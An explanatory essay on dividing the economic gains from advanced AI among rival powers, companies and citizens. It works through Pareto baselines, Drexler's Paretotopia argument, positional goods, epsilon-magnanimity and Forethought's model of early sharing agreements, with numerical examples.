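# Distributing the gains from advanced AI so that all parties are better off

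## The parties, the baseline and the meaning of "better off"

Advanced artificial intelligence could make the world far richer, and researchers in AI governance, economics and philosophy have begun to work out how states, companies and citizens might divide the gains. The central question is whether those parties can agree on a division that leaves all of them better off. Most of these researchers have in mind systems far more capable than today's. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) picture cheap machines that could take over almost all human labour, including scientific research, and economic growth that speeds up by several orders of magnitude. They assume this scenario and do not argue that it is likely.

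Suppose two rival powers and one AI company stand to gain from advanced AI. The company is based in the first power and builds the most capable AI systems in the world. If those systems keep improving, the company could earn more than any firm in history, and its home government could gain tax revenue and military strength. The second power has its own AI programme and could still overtake them both. The company fears that its government might seize its work, the first power fears that the company might become too rich to tax, and each power fears that a rival might become able to dictate terms. The gains could be large enough to leave all three with many times what they have now, but the size of the gains does not determine how they will be divided.

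The two powers most fear a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all others. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a simple numerical example. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can match people at most tasks.) Each power controls 10 units of resources today. Whichever gains the advantage ends up with 10,000 units, and the other falls to 1. The units are arbitrary, and the examples below use the same ones.

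### Whose interests differ

Real negotiations would involve many more than three parties, and the parties would vary widely. In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) hoped for policies that the US military, the Chinese Communist Party and billionaires could all accept and that would also make the rural poor well off.

The leading states are the United States and China. The consultancy BCG (2026) compared countries on 19 variables covering capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and computing power. It found that the United States had kept its lead, mainly because of talent and investment, while China had continued to close the gap in computing power. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that their rivalry strongly influences how AI's benefits reach other countries.

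Poor countries have a different worry, which is that they may no longer be able to grow by offering cheap labour to manufacturers. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report on profit-sharing pledges by AI companies, gives two reasons. New technology favours skilled work, which makes cheap unskilled labour less of an advantage, and global supply chains leave less room to use unskilled workers in place of other inputs. A poor country's income could fall below its present level while world output rises sharply. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) warns that the present course of AI development risks excluding billions of people from meaningful access to its benefits.

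O'Keefe and colleagues observed in 2020 that a small number of companies already did much of the AI research and development, because they had the talent, data and computing power. They thought low marginal costs and network effects could push the industry further towards one or a few dominant firms. But they noted that economists disagree on where the industry is heading, and that if AI capabilities transfer poorly between fields, each industry could end up with its own monopoly. Shareholders would collect most of the profits either way. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on why the US government might share some of its gains abroad, also counts the governments of countries where developers are based among the likely winners.

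Within a country, people who live mainly on wages have different interests from people who live mainly on capital. Bostrom and colleagues point out that wage income has always been spread more evenly than capital income, so AI that replaces labour would shift income towards the more unequal source. AI could also change who is rich. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish *concentration*, in which wealth and influence become more unequal, from *permutation*, in which a person's future wealth depends less on their present wealth. In their extreme case of permutation, everyone's name goes into an urn, and each person draws a name and takes over that person's holdings. Total wealth stays the same, but in expectation a poor person gains from the draw and a rich person loses.

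Other people have no part in the negotiations. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If its development goes catastrophically wrong, she suffers with everyone else. She has nothing to withhold, so no negotiator needs her consent. A deal between two powers could benefit both and harm her, so anyone who says a deal is good for "everyone" should say who is included.

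### Terms for gains and losses

Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement* if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off, measured against a stated baseline. If two powers hold 10 units each, a move to 15 and 10 is a Pareto improvement, but a move to 1,000 and 9 is not, even though the total is much larger, because one power loses a unit.

Under a looser test, proposed by the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, a change is a *potential improvement* if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. The move to 1,000 and 9 passes, since the winner could hand over 2 units and keep 998. Suppose that AI doubles a country's output from 100 to 200 while total wages fall from 60 to 50. Owners of capital go from 40 to 150. They could pay the workers 11 and leave both groups ahead, but the rise in output doesn't ensure that they will. A forecast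 of great wealth therefore supports, by itself, only the claim of a potential improvement. Most of the dispute about sharing is over the payment that would make it an actual one.

Both tests also depend on when one applies them. *Ex ante*, a deal is good for a party if it improves that party's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. *Ex post*, it is good for the party if the party does better in the outcome that actually occurs. For example, a household that pays 1 unit a year to insure against a small chance of losing 100 in a fire may well have improved its prospects, but it is 1 unit poorer in every year without a fire.

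The same holds for the two powers. Suppose they agree in advance to take 5,000 units each. Whichever would have won the race gives up about 5,000 units by keeping the agreement, so the deal can be a Pareto improvement ex ante but, in this model, never ex post. Forethought accepts this because both parties know it when they sign. It worries more that a party may later grow wiser and regret having reasoned poorly, even given what it knew at the time.

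Judging whether a deal improves a party's prospects requires putting a value on gambles. Drexler and Forethought both do this with *logarithmic utility*, under which each doubling of resources adds the same value. In an example from Drexler's later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much value as a rise from $100 million to $200 million.

The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that a party values as much as the gamble. Forethought's scale measures value as the base-10 logarithm of the amount, so 10,000 units have a value of 4 and 1 unit has a value of 0. If a power has an even chance of ending the race with either amount, the race has an expected value of 2. A guaranteed 100 units also has a value of 2, so the certainty equivalent is 100 units, and the power should prefer any larger guaranteed amount to the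 race.

The *disagreement point* is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. Here it is the race, worth 100 units to each side. The *surplus* is what is left to divide after each side has received as much as it would get without a deal. Here it is 10,000 − 100 − 100 = 9,800 units.

That surplus depends heavily on using the logarithm of resources to measure their value. In another example Forethought uses the square root, which describes a party less averse to risk. With the square root, the race would be worth about 2,550 units to each power, and the surplus would shrink to about 4,900. A power that valued every unit equally would value the race at just over 5,000 units and would have nothing to gain from a deal. So anyone who finds a very large surplus has assumed that states dread ruin much more than they want total control. That seems true of most citizens but is less clearly true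 of every leader who might negotiate.

### Today's holdings or the world without a deal

The *baseline* is the situation we compare an outcome with to decide whether a party is better off. It can be what each party holds today or what each could expect without a deal. The same division can leave a party better off by one baseline and worse off by the other.

Suppose the first power has pulled ahead, and both sides now think it has a 95% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. With logarithmic utility, the race is worth about 6,310 units to the leader and about 1.6 units to its rival. Both still hold 10 units today. The table compares an even split of the 10,000 units with a very lopsided one.

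| Division | Party | Receives | Against today's 10 units | Against the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Leader | 5,000 | better | worse |
| Even | Rival | 5,000 | better | better |
| Lopsided | Leader | 9,995 | better | better |
| Lopsided | Rival | 5 | worse | better |

The even split would give the leader 500 times what it has now, but the leader would still have reason to refuse it. The split is a Pareto improvement over today's holdings, but it leaves the leader, whose consent matters most, worse off than at the disagreement point.

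The lopsided split has the opposite defect, because the rival gives up half of what it owns and still counts as better off, since it would probably have lost even more in the race. This is a serious weakness of the no-deal baseline, which takes each side's alternative as given, however it came about. A power that can threaten its rival with something bad enough could take nearly everything and still describe the result as a mutual gain. Using today's holdings as the baseline gives some protection against that, but an agreement that improves on today's holdings and not on the no-deal outcome may give the stronger side no reason to sign.

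It seems best to use both baselines, for different purposes. The no-deal baseline helps predict whether a party will agree. Comparing the agreement with today's holdings shows whether it leaves anyone poorer. Some divisions, such as a split of 7,000 and 3,000, pass both tests.

A division can pass both tests and still not be the best available. Bostrom and colleagues call an outcome inefficient if it is Pareto inferior to another possible outcome, meaning that the other outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody. If the two powers ended up with 7,000 and 2,000 units because they had spent the remaining 1,000 on weapons aimed at each other, both would be better off on either baseline, but they would have wasted a tenth of the total.

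### The main proposals and the baselines they use

Proposals for sharing AI's gains have a fairly short history. At the end of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the "common good principle", which holds that advanced AI should serve all of humanity. Drexler's 2018 talk presented shared abundance as a goal that rival parties could all prefer. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues published the full case for the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of any extremely large profits it later makes. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and Clare, 2025) examined ways of spreading the gains between countries. Forethought's 2026 paper discussed early deals, which the parties make while still unsure who will lead.

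These proposals use different baselines. Forethought compares a deal with each power's prospects in the race before its outcome is known. A deal is good for a power if the power prefers its guaranteed share to its chances without a deal.

Judging whether the Windfall Clause makes both the company and the recipients better off takes two comparisons. The company's position is judged by its prospects when it signs. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise has a low expected cost, because the company would owe large payments only in the unlikely event of enormous profits, and that it may earn the company goodwill in the meantime. The recipients' position is compared with a world without the clause. In a talk on the same project, O'Keefe (2019) described the aim as a distribution closer to the best one than the world would otherwise get. A worker who loses a job to AI could therefore be better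 off than without the clause but still poorer than today.

Most work on international benefit-sharing uses the default course of events as its baseline. GovAI, the research centre that published the 2025 report, defines benefit-sharing as efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's benefits, and "accelerate" implies a comparison with how fast those benefits would have spread anyway. Public funds that compensate for lost wages usually use the person's income before the loss, which is closer to a baseline of today's holdings.

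Bostrom and colleagues set a more demanding standard. Using their example of a girl in Azerbaijan, they argue that everyone exposed to the risks of building superintelligent AI should receive a share of the benefits as compensation. This implies comparing her situation with a world in which nobody had imposed the risk on her. A small rise in her family's income would pass a test based on what they have today, but it might still be poor compensation for a chance of catastrophe that she never accepted.

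*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* describes outcomes in which "(almost) everyone is better off, and (almost) no one is worse off" than in the current state. The word "almost" makes this weaker than a strict Pareto improvement. Drexler leaves out the upheaval that great technological change would bring, so the comparison covers resources and little else. Using today's holdings as the baseline also does not by itself give a leader who expects to win the race a reason to share. For that, Drexler relies on the further claim that once the total is large enough, taking most of it is worth little more than taking a fair part.

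## How a much larger total changes the value of taking more

Drexler claims that taking most of a very large total is worth little more than taking a fair part. He supports this with diagrams of two parties, A and B, who divide a single stock of resources. He changes only the size of the stock from one diagram to the next.

### From a fixed total to a thousandfold expansion

Suppose two parties, A and B, each hold 0.5 of a total of 1. While the total is fixed, whatever A gains, B loses. Measuring value with the logarithm, so that each doubling adds the same amount, changes the sizes of the gains and losses, but the conflict remains. If A goes from 0.5 to 0.9, it gains a little less than one doubling, while B drops from 0.5 to 0.1 and loses more than two. A still wants to make the move, even though B loses far more than A gains.

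If the total grows by half, to 1.5, an equal split gives each party 0.75. Both can gain, but each could still get much more at the other's expense. If A takes all of the growth, it has 1.0 and B stays at 0.5. If A takes 90% of the new total, it has 1.35 and B has 0.15, less than a third of what B started with.

If the total grows to 1,000 times its original size and A takes all of the growth, A has 999.5 and B still has 0.5. If A instead takes 90% of the total, A has 900 and B has 100, which is 200 times B's original holding. In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler points out that taking 90%, which used to be the harsher of the two greedy strategies, is now the milder one. (The switch comes when the total reaches five times its original size, because a tenth of 5 is the 0.5 that B began with.) One party can therefore take a very large share and still leave everyone else far better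 off than before.

For A, going from 0.5 to 500 is almost ten doublings, while going from 500 to 900 adds less than one more. "Greed brings risk", Drexler writes, because trying to take nearly everything creates a conflict that a fairer aim would have avoided. He concludes that once A allows for this risk, it should expect to lose by the attempt, and that its best course is to aim for a division that looks at least reasonably fair to the other parties.

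Drexler labels the region of the diagram where all parties see very large gains "Paretotopia". It includes both an equal split of the 1,000 units and a split of 700 and 300. The parties can prefer any of these outcomes to a fight without agreeing on what is fair, and Drexler suggests in a later article that rival ideas of fairness would matter less.

### The risk at which a grab stops paying

Drexler's diagrams show what each division is worth, but they don't quantify the risk of trying for more. A simple calculation, which is not his, can do so. Suppose A can either have half of the new total for certain or try for 90%. If the attempt fails, A loses its whole share of the growth to the conflict and keeps only the 0.5 it holds today. We can then calculate how high the risk of failure must be before A would do better to accept half.

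If the total is 1,000 and A has logarithmic utility, accepting half gives A a utility of ln(500) = 6.21, successfully taking more gives ln(900) = 6.80, and failing gives ln(0.5) = −0.69. Compared with accepting half, success adds 0.59 and failure subtracts 6.91. A would therefore need odds of nearly 12 to 1 in its favour, or a risk of failure below about 8%. For a total T times today's, the risk of failure must be below ln(1.8) / ln(1.8T). If A values every unit equally, it must be below 0.4T / (0.9T − 0.5).

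| New total, as a multiple of today's | Highest risk worth running, logarithmic utility | Highest risk worth running, linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 59% | 71% |
| 10 | 20% | 47% |
| 100 | 11% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 44% |

The first column of results supports Drexler. With 50% growth, A would gamble even if it thought failure somewhat more likely than success. With thousandfold growth, it should gamble only if it is very sure of winning. Under linear utility, the highest chance of failure A should accept also falls as the total grows, but it levels off at just over 44%.

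The fall occurs because growth increases the loss from failure, from 0.41 at 1.5 times today's total to 6.91 at 1,000 times. The gain from success stays at 0.59. Under logarithmic utility, moving from 50% to 90% of the total is worth the same at every scale, since 900 is 1.8 times 500 just as 1.35 is 1.8 times 0.75. Drexler's argument therefore depends on how much a party would lose if its grab failed.

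Suppose that failure left A with a tenth of the *new* total instead of its old 0.5. The limit would then be about 27% under logarithmic utility and 50% under linear utility, whether the total grew by half or a thousandfold. Drexler's article mentions global destruction as a possible result of conflict, and in a war between nuclear powers both sides could well lose everything they had hoped to gain. But rivals can also compete for a larger share through subsidies, export controls and patents. The loser of such a contest might still live in a much richer world and collect a modest part of its wealth. In these contests, the thousandfold expansion gives the stronger party no new reason to hold back.

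A confident leader may still be willing to risk trying for most of the total. A power that puts its chance of failure at 5% would try for 90% of a total that had grown a thousandfold, and the total would have to grow about 70,000-fold before a 5% risk became too high. A larger total therefore deters parties that doubt their chances much more than it deters a clear front-runner.

The calculation also treats the half share as safe. If A thinks there is a 10% chance that B will break the agreement and leave A with only its original 0.5, the largest risk A is ready to run at 1,000 times today's total rises from 8% to about 17%.

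### One decision or many

Drexler is aware that the logarithm is not quite what he needs. It treats a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 as equal to one from $100 million to $200 million, but he says in a footnote to the article that most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling a windfall that had already changed their lives. He infers that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which a person judges it, so the difference between 500 and 900 seems small to someone at 0.5.

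His argument is much stronger if each doubling adds only half as much value as the one before, which is a stronger assumption than logarithmic utility. In the same gamble, the highest risk worth running is then 47% when the total grows by half, and about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,250, when it grows a thousandfold. In this model, the extra share loses nearly all its value as the total grows. If most decision-makers value gains this way, even a very confident leader should accept half.

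However, they would have to decide before the growth arrives. Drexler says in the same footnote that decision-makers must face what is in effect a single decision about the whole expansion, rather than a series of small ones. To a leader who already holds 500 units, the gap between 500 and 900 may seem large again.

Growth that comes in steps weakens the argument even under plain logarithmic utility. A total that grows by 50% per round takes about 17 rounds to grow 1,000-fold. If the parties bargain again in each round, and a party that fails loses only its share of that round's growth, the highest risk worth running is 59% in each round. At the world's usual growth rate, which Drexler puts at about 3.5% a year, 1,000-fold growth takes about 200 years, and the highest risk worth running is 94% each year. Even very fast growth may not remove the problem. If the total doubled every year, it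 would grow more than 1,000-fold within ten years, but for a government that decided year by year, the highest risk worth running would still be 46% each year.

Whether a failure now would forfeit later growth matters more than speed. If a grab in the first year started a war that ended all later growth, the party would be risking the whole expansion at once, and the 8% limit would apply again. The limit would not apply if the loser could rejoin the next round on roughly the old terms. Leaders who don't expect the expansion will also not consider it in their decisions, whatever its true size.

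Drexler therefore devoted much of the 2018 talk to expectations. He thought that expansion on this scale lay outside policymakers' "Overton window", the range of ideas that a community takes seriously at a given time. He proposed that researchers first work through cautious versions of the idea, such as cheap solar energy and widespread automation. Unofficial talks between countries, known as track-two diplomacy, could then produce draft agreements for governments to turn to if events later discredited business as usual. He expected that a fight over resources in the South China Sea would then look absurd.

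This is a sensible plan for getting people to see the choice as a single one, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Governments may learn about rapid growth by watching it happen, and by then they will already be making decisions one step at a time.

### Status and other positional goods

All these calculations assume that A cares only about how much it has, but people also care about how much they have compared with others. Economists call a good *positional* if its value to a person depends on how much of it other people have. A larger total cannot raise everyone's rank, because one party moves up only if another moves down.

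To measure how much people care about relative income, Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked some 250 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year and others would earn $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 and others would earn $200,000. About half chose the first world, preferring to earn more than other people even though it halved their own income.

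In the answers, attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods, and vacation time was the least positional. Seven years later, Solnick and Hemenway compared a wider range of things in *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (2005). In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Mea Culpa*, they report that health and safety were among the least positional and that good things were more positional than bad ones. They found no significant influence of age, gender or income.

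Harvard students and staff are an unusual group. In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) put similar questions to 1,552 people in Germany in December 2022 and let them answer that they had no preference. In the income question, respondents could receive €3,000 a month while others received €2,000, or €4,000 while others received €6,000. The smaller income that put them ahead was chosen by 32.8%. The equivalent share was 25.3% for leisure time and 16.4% for debt. The intelligence of one's own child was the only item for which more people chose relative advantage than the larger amount.

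To check whether these answers reflect a concern with rank, Behringer and colleagues also asked people how often they compare themselves with others. Those who do so more often were more likely to choose the positional world for every item except debt. The link remained for most items after the researchers controlled for attitudes to work, satisfaction with income and views on the environment, but for leisure it was no longer statistically significant.

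One of their weaker results fits poorly with the argument from abundance. After controlling for all the other attitudes, the researchers found that people who were satisfied with their income were more likely to choose the smaller income that put them ahead. They suspect that people who feel short of money choose the larger amount because they need it, which would hide some of their concern with rank. If so, people might care more about rank once they are rich enough not to worry about money. A single survey of present-day incomes can't show what would happen at 1,000 times those incomes, but it gives no reason to assume that the concern would fade.

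Concern for rank can change the calculation. Suppose that A values only its share of the total and that a failed grab leaves A with 0.5 while B takes the rest. The limits are then the same as under linear utility: 71% at 1.5 times today's total and 44% at 1,000 times. If the conflict instead ruins the growth for both sides and leaves each with 0.5, A's share is still one half, the same as if it had accepted, so A would have nothing to lose by trying.

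Few parties are so single-minded. The surveys show that many people would give up a quarter or half of an income for higher rank, but not that anyone would give up a thousandfold gain. The surveys also put hypothetical questions to private individuals, while most parties to an early deal would be governments and companies. Still, the results suggest that concern with rank is common enough that a model that ignores it will overstate how easily people settle for an equal share.

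Drexler replies that growth can raise everyone's living standards without changing anyone's rank. In the talk, he imagines billionaires who stay on top and build starships, while the world's poor stay at the bottom and have only orbital spacecraft. This answers the objection for people who want to *keep* their position. A billionaire who fears he would lose his place by sharing can accept a plan that makes everyone richer in proportion.

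A larger total does not help when two parties want the same position. The United States and China can't both be the world's leading power, and a plan that preserves present ranks will disappoint whichever of them expected to rise. The article therefore claims only that a vast increase in resources can reduce the problem "to some degree".

### Power over others

The desire for power over other people is harder to satisfy with a larger total. Producing more goods does not give a ruler obedience, and the people who would have to obey count his gain as their loss. Drexler concedes that the value people place on such power "remains problematic". He adds that technology could make defence stable even between parties with very unequal resources. That would help a government that seeks power out of fear, but it would not satisfy a leader who wants power for its own sake.

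Bostrom and colleagues are more hopeful, suggesting that most people's desire for power fades quickly once they control their own lives. They write that most people would much rather be certain of power over their own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of no power. The expected number of lives under a person's control is one in both cases, so this preference shows that control over the other nine lives matters much less to them than control over their own.

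If this is right, citizens should prefer an arrangement that spreads power widely, for much the same reason that Drexler's two parties should prefer to share resources. But the people who negotiate for states and companies have usually competed for years to gain authority, and some of them may want far more power than the typical person does. Citizens therefore have reason to watch their negotiators closely, since a leader could turn down a deal that nearly everyone he represents would accept.

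### Goals that value every further unit equally

For some goals, more resources are always useful. A person can eat only so much, but someone who wants to create as many happy lives as possible can always create more. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how people with different values might share the future, treats such goals as *linear*, meaning that twice the resources achieve twice as much. Linear goals need not be noble, and the essay's examples include wanting to own galaxies as collector's items, wanting ever more shrines to oneself, and valuing 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000.

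Forethought argues that abundance makes linear goals more important. People have several kinds of goals at once. While they are poor, they spend mainly on themselves, because an extra unit of food or housing is worth a great deal to them. As they grow richer, they satisfy those wants and spend more on goals that still benefit from extra resources. Someone whose choices today fit the logarithmic model could therefore behave like a linear spender once they are a million times richer.

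Suppose A's utility is the natural logarithm of its resources plus 0.01 for every unit it owns. Moderate growth in the total then makes A less willing to take risks to get more, but extreme growth makes it more willing again. When A has 0.5 units, an extra unit is at first worth about 200 times as much to its ordinary wants (the logarithm) as to its linear goal, so the linear goal hardly affects what A does now. At 1.5 times today's total, the highest risk worth running to take more is 59%, as before. It falls to about 16% at around 50 times today's total, then rises to 28% at 1,000 times and 44% at 100,000 times.

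Linear goals are a serious problem for the claim that a larger total is always better for cooperation. How serious depends on how many powerful people have such goals, and there is little evidence on that. Forethought notes that cosmic-scale values are very unusual today, but thinks they could become more common because enormous wealth would shift attention towards them and people might adopt them after long reflection with the help of advanced AI.

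Drexler's article notes that some desires can be fully satisfied, so the value of extra resources falls even faster than his model assumes. Drexler also expects information goods to become more important, and one person's use of software or a medical discovery leaves just as much for everyone else. Both points are sound for ordinary consumption, but they don't answer Forethought's objection, which is about what people will want once their ordinary wants are satisfied.

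Parties with linear goals can still reach agreement. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that groups with different values who compete for power may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one of them takes everything. In the table's linear column, A should fight for a thousandfold total only if it thinks its risk of failure is below 44%. An even contest carries a 50% risk, so A should accept half instead.

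Groups can also gain when they want different things. Forethought imagines that most people want a comfortable, familiar future, while a minority of utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies within reach, each gets nearly everything it wants. Sometimes the same resources can serve both groups. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could agree to build a society whose members are blissful and wise. Forethought calls this a "hybrid good", because it achieves more by each group's standards than dividing the resources would.

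The gains shrink when both groups have linear goals and each needs its resources arranged in one very particular way. Then no mixture serves both groups well, and each might as well use its own resources alone. Groups with similar values can even gain less from a deal than groups with different ones. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob would each probably gain more from a deal with Claudia than from a deal with each other.

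So a party's attitude to growth matters less than it first seems, and the overlap between the parties' goals matters more. Two powers that each want to fill the galaxy with their own civilisation have little to trade, however large the total becomes. If one wants security at home and the other wants to settle space, they may have a great deal to trade. Drexler's later synthesis of his work, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, lists abundance alongside uncertainty, which pushes parties towards cooperation, and tools that let them verify each other's conduct. This is more plausible than the claim that abundance would be enough by itself.

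### A small share for everyone

Drexler's argument gives A a reason to leave B a fair share only if B can resist, because B's opposition could ruin A's plans. If B can't resist, taking more carries no risk, and A should take as much as it can under every utility model used above. Drexler says he wants the rural poor to become well off, but his two-party argument doesn't explain why a powerful country would make that happen.

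Bostrom and colleagues give another argument that abundance favours sharing benefits broadly. They ask how the prospect of extremely capable AI should change a person's political priorities, whatever those are now. Someone who cares a little about reducing poverty might oppose a large programme today because it costs too much, but should support the same programme if it took only a tiny part of national income.

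In the paper's example, the economy grows until 5% of world output could give every person alive an income of $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare and entertainment. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, that requires world output of about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on how one measures it, or about six doublings. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings at that pace would take about two centuries. But the paper cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doublings could come every year or even every month after machines reach human-level intelligence. A guaranteed income today would be much smaller, would take a larger share of output and might lead many people to stop working. These usual objections would each lose much of their force in an economy that large.

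In an even richer world, a single state might be able to give everyone on Earth an excellent life with 0.1% of its output. Whether such a state gives 0.1% or nothing could decide whether billions of people stay poor, while the same choice by a poor state makes little difference to the world. Increasing the rich state's share from 0.1% to 10% might then add little by comparison.

Bostrom and colleagues therefore think the top priority in such a world is to keep generosity above zero. They call this aim *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity. It covers any goal that takes few resources and that people object to only because of the resources it takes. One of their examples is a planner who cares mostly about cheap meat and only slightly about animals. While the country is poor, the planner allows factory farming. As the country grows richer, even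 this slight concern eventually leads the planner to discourage it, whereas a planner who did not care about animals at all would never do so.

The powerful would have to give up much less under this argument than under Drexler's. A leader could keep 99.9% of a vast total and still satisfy it. The argument also covers people with no bargaining power, such as the girl in Azerbaijan, and it does not depend on how bad a failed grab would be.

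A weakness of this argument is that it needs somebody with resources to care at least slightly about others. Evidence on the very rich is mixed. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn some $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. It takes this as weak evidence that people would not give a much larger proportion if they were much richer. Bostrom and colleagues don't need the proportion to rise, because a constant small percentage of a much larger total would be plenty for their purposes. Their worked example uses 5%, and they say that the ten richest Americans were giving at about twice that rate.

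Their argument also doesn't ease the struggle over the remaining 95% or 99.9%. Two powers could both intend to be generous to the rest of the world and still go to war over which of them will own nearly everything. Drexler's argument addresses that struggle, since it gives rivals who can hurt each other a reason to share. People who can't hurt anyone have to rely on the other argument.

Bostrom and colleagues see two ways to secure the small share. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence over the future, or one extremely powerful actor could turn out to be generous. The first seems much safer. Suppose that each actor has a 20% chance, independently of the others, of caring nothing for anyone else, and that any one actor could afford to meet everybody's basic needs. The chance that nobody pays is then 20% with a single actor in control, but less than 1% with three.

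## Agreements made before anyone knows who will lead

A clear front-runner has little reason to share the gains from AI, however large they become. Forethought therefore proposes that rivals agree to share them before there is a front-runner, while each still has a serious chance of losing.

### Insurance against losing the race

These agreements work like ordinary insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy while neither knows whether lightning will strike the house. Once it has struck, the insurer has no reason to sell one. Forethought gives the example of two people, A and B, who face two equally likely outcomes. In one, A has 100 units and B has 25, and in the other the amounts are reversed. If each measures value by the square root of what they hold, the gamble is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 56.25 units. If they agree to split the total equally, each gets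 62.5 units in either outcome. Each would have averaged 62.5 units anyway, so the whole gain comes from removing the risk.

Any two risk-averse people can gain from agreeing in advance to share what they end up with, unless their fortunes always rise and fall together. The mathematical basis is Jensen's inequality. If each extra unit of resources adds less value than the one before, a certain amount is worth more than a gamble with the same average.

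When two powers race for a decisive strategic advantage, one wins only if the other loses. Forethought's model of this race, in which the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1, works for any odds. If the first power wins with probability p, the race has an expected value of 4p to it and 4(1 − p) to its rival on the base-10 logarithmic scale. The certainty equivalents are therefore 10^(4p) and 10^(4(1−p)) units, which leaves a surplus of 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p)).

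| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's certainty equivalent | Rival's certainty equivalent | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Some agreement is possible at any odds short of certainty, but the terms become more lopsided as the odds become more uneven. At even odds, both powers would accept any division that gave each of them more than 1% of the total. If one power is 99% likely to win, it will want at least 91%. An even split gives each power 5,000 units, which have a value of about 3.7. A power prefers this to racing if its chance of winning is below 3.7 / 4, or about 92.5%, so both powers prefer an even split as long as neither has a higher chance than that.

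Forethought also thinks such a deal could benefit people outside it. If one ruler controlled everything, nobody could escape his values, whereas two systems would at least allow comparison and competition. The two powers could also spend part of the surplus on public goods and both still prefer the deal to the race, though nothing in the model would make them spend it that way.

### Why the surplus shrinks, and why the leader may wait

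The surplus is largest at even odds, and it falls faster and faster as the odds move towards certainty. News can move the odds in either direction, but two rational powers can't expect it to raise or lower them on average. If both expected the leader's chance to rise from 80% to 85%, they would already put it at 85%. News that is equally likely to raise or lower the leader's chance by the same amount reduces the expected surplus, because a move towards certainty removes more surplus than an equal move towards even odds adds.

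For example, suppose the leader has an 80% chance today, which makes the surplus about 8,409 units. By next year its chance will be either 95% or 65%, with equal probability. The surplus will then be 3,688 or 9,577, an average of about 6,633.

The leader may still want to wait. Suppose the powers always split the surplus equally. An agreement today would give the leader about 5,789 units and its rival 4,211. An agreement next year would give the leader either 8,154 or 5,186 units, which it values as much as a guaranteed 6,500. The rival would get 1,846 or 4,814, which it values as much as a guaranteed 2,980 or so.

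Forethought proposes solving this with a side payment. The rival could offer the leader 6,700 units today and keep 3,300, which would leave both better off than if they waited. Forethought concludes that two rational powers should sign early even if one is already well ahead.

The gain from signing now, which funds the side payment, is smaller than the fall in the surplus suggests. If the powers are certain to sign next year, they will still have 10,000 units to divide, and they lose only certainty about the terms by waiting. In this example, that certainty is worth about 500 units to the two of them together. Domestic politics or slightly more optimism about their own side's odds could easily persuade a leader to give that up and wait. The stronger reason to sign soon is that one side might win first and then have no need of an agreement.

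### How much depends on the fear of losing

If both powers have linear utility, the surplus disappears whatever each side's odds of winning, unless conflict itself would destroy some of the total. If a fight would destroy a fifth of it, the powers could share the roughly 2,000 units they saved by not fighting. That saving would not shrink as one side pulled ahead, but the leader would refuse an even split once its chance of winning passed 62.5%.

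Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives a similar example. Two states can agree on a division of $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting has an expected value of $30 for each state, so both should prefer any division that gives each between $31 and $69. Fearon adds that risk aversion widens this range, and that two risk-averse states would have a range of acceptable bargains even if war cost nothing. This is the situation in Forethought's model, where the race costs nothing and the whole surplus comes from risk aversion.

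Fearon thinks it plausible that states are risk-averse in this way, because leaders usually want to keep their territory and power. He likens a leader who enjoys such risks to a compulsive gambler, and suggests Hitler as a possible example. His argument needs only a mild aversion to risk, enough for a state to prefer half of the prize to an even chance of all or nothing. Forethought's logarithmic utility implies a much stronger aversion, with a government taking 101 units out of 10,000 over an even chance of the whole, even though its rival would then hold 98 times as much. Few governments would feel secure in that position. With the milder square-root utility, a state would refuse an even split if its chance of winning were above about 70%.

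Leaders may also fear defeat less than their citizens do. Fearon thinks cases where leaders can enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its burdens are very important in practice, though he leaves them out of his model. A president who expected to stay in office after losing a technological race would have less reason than the country's citizens to insure against losing.

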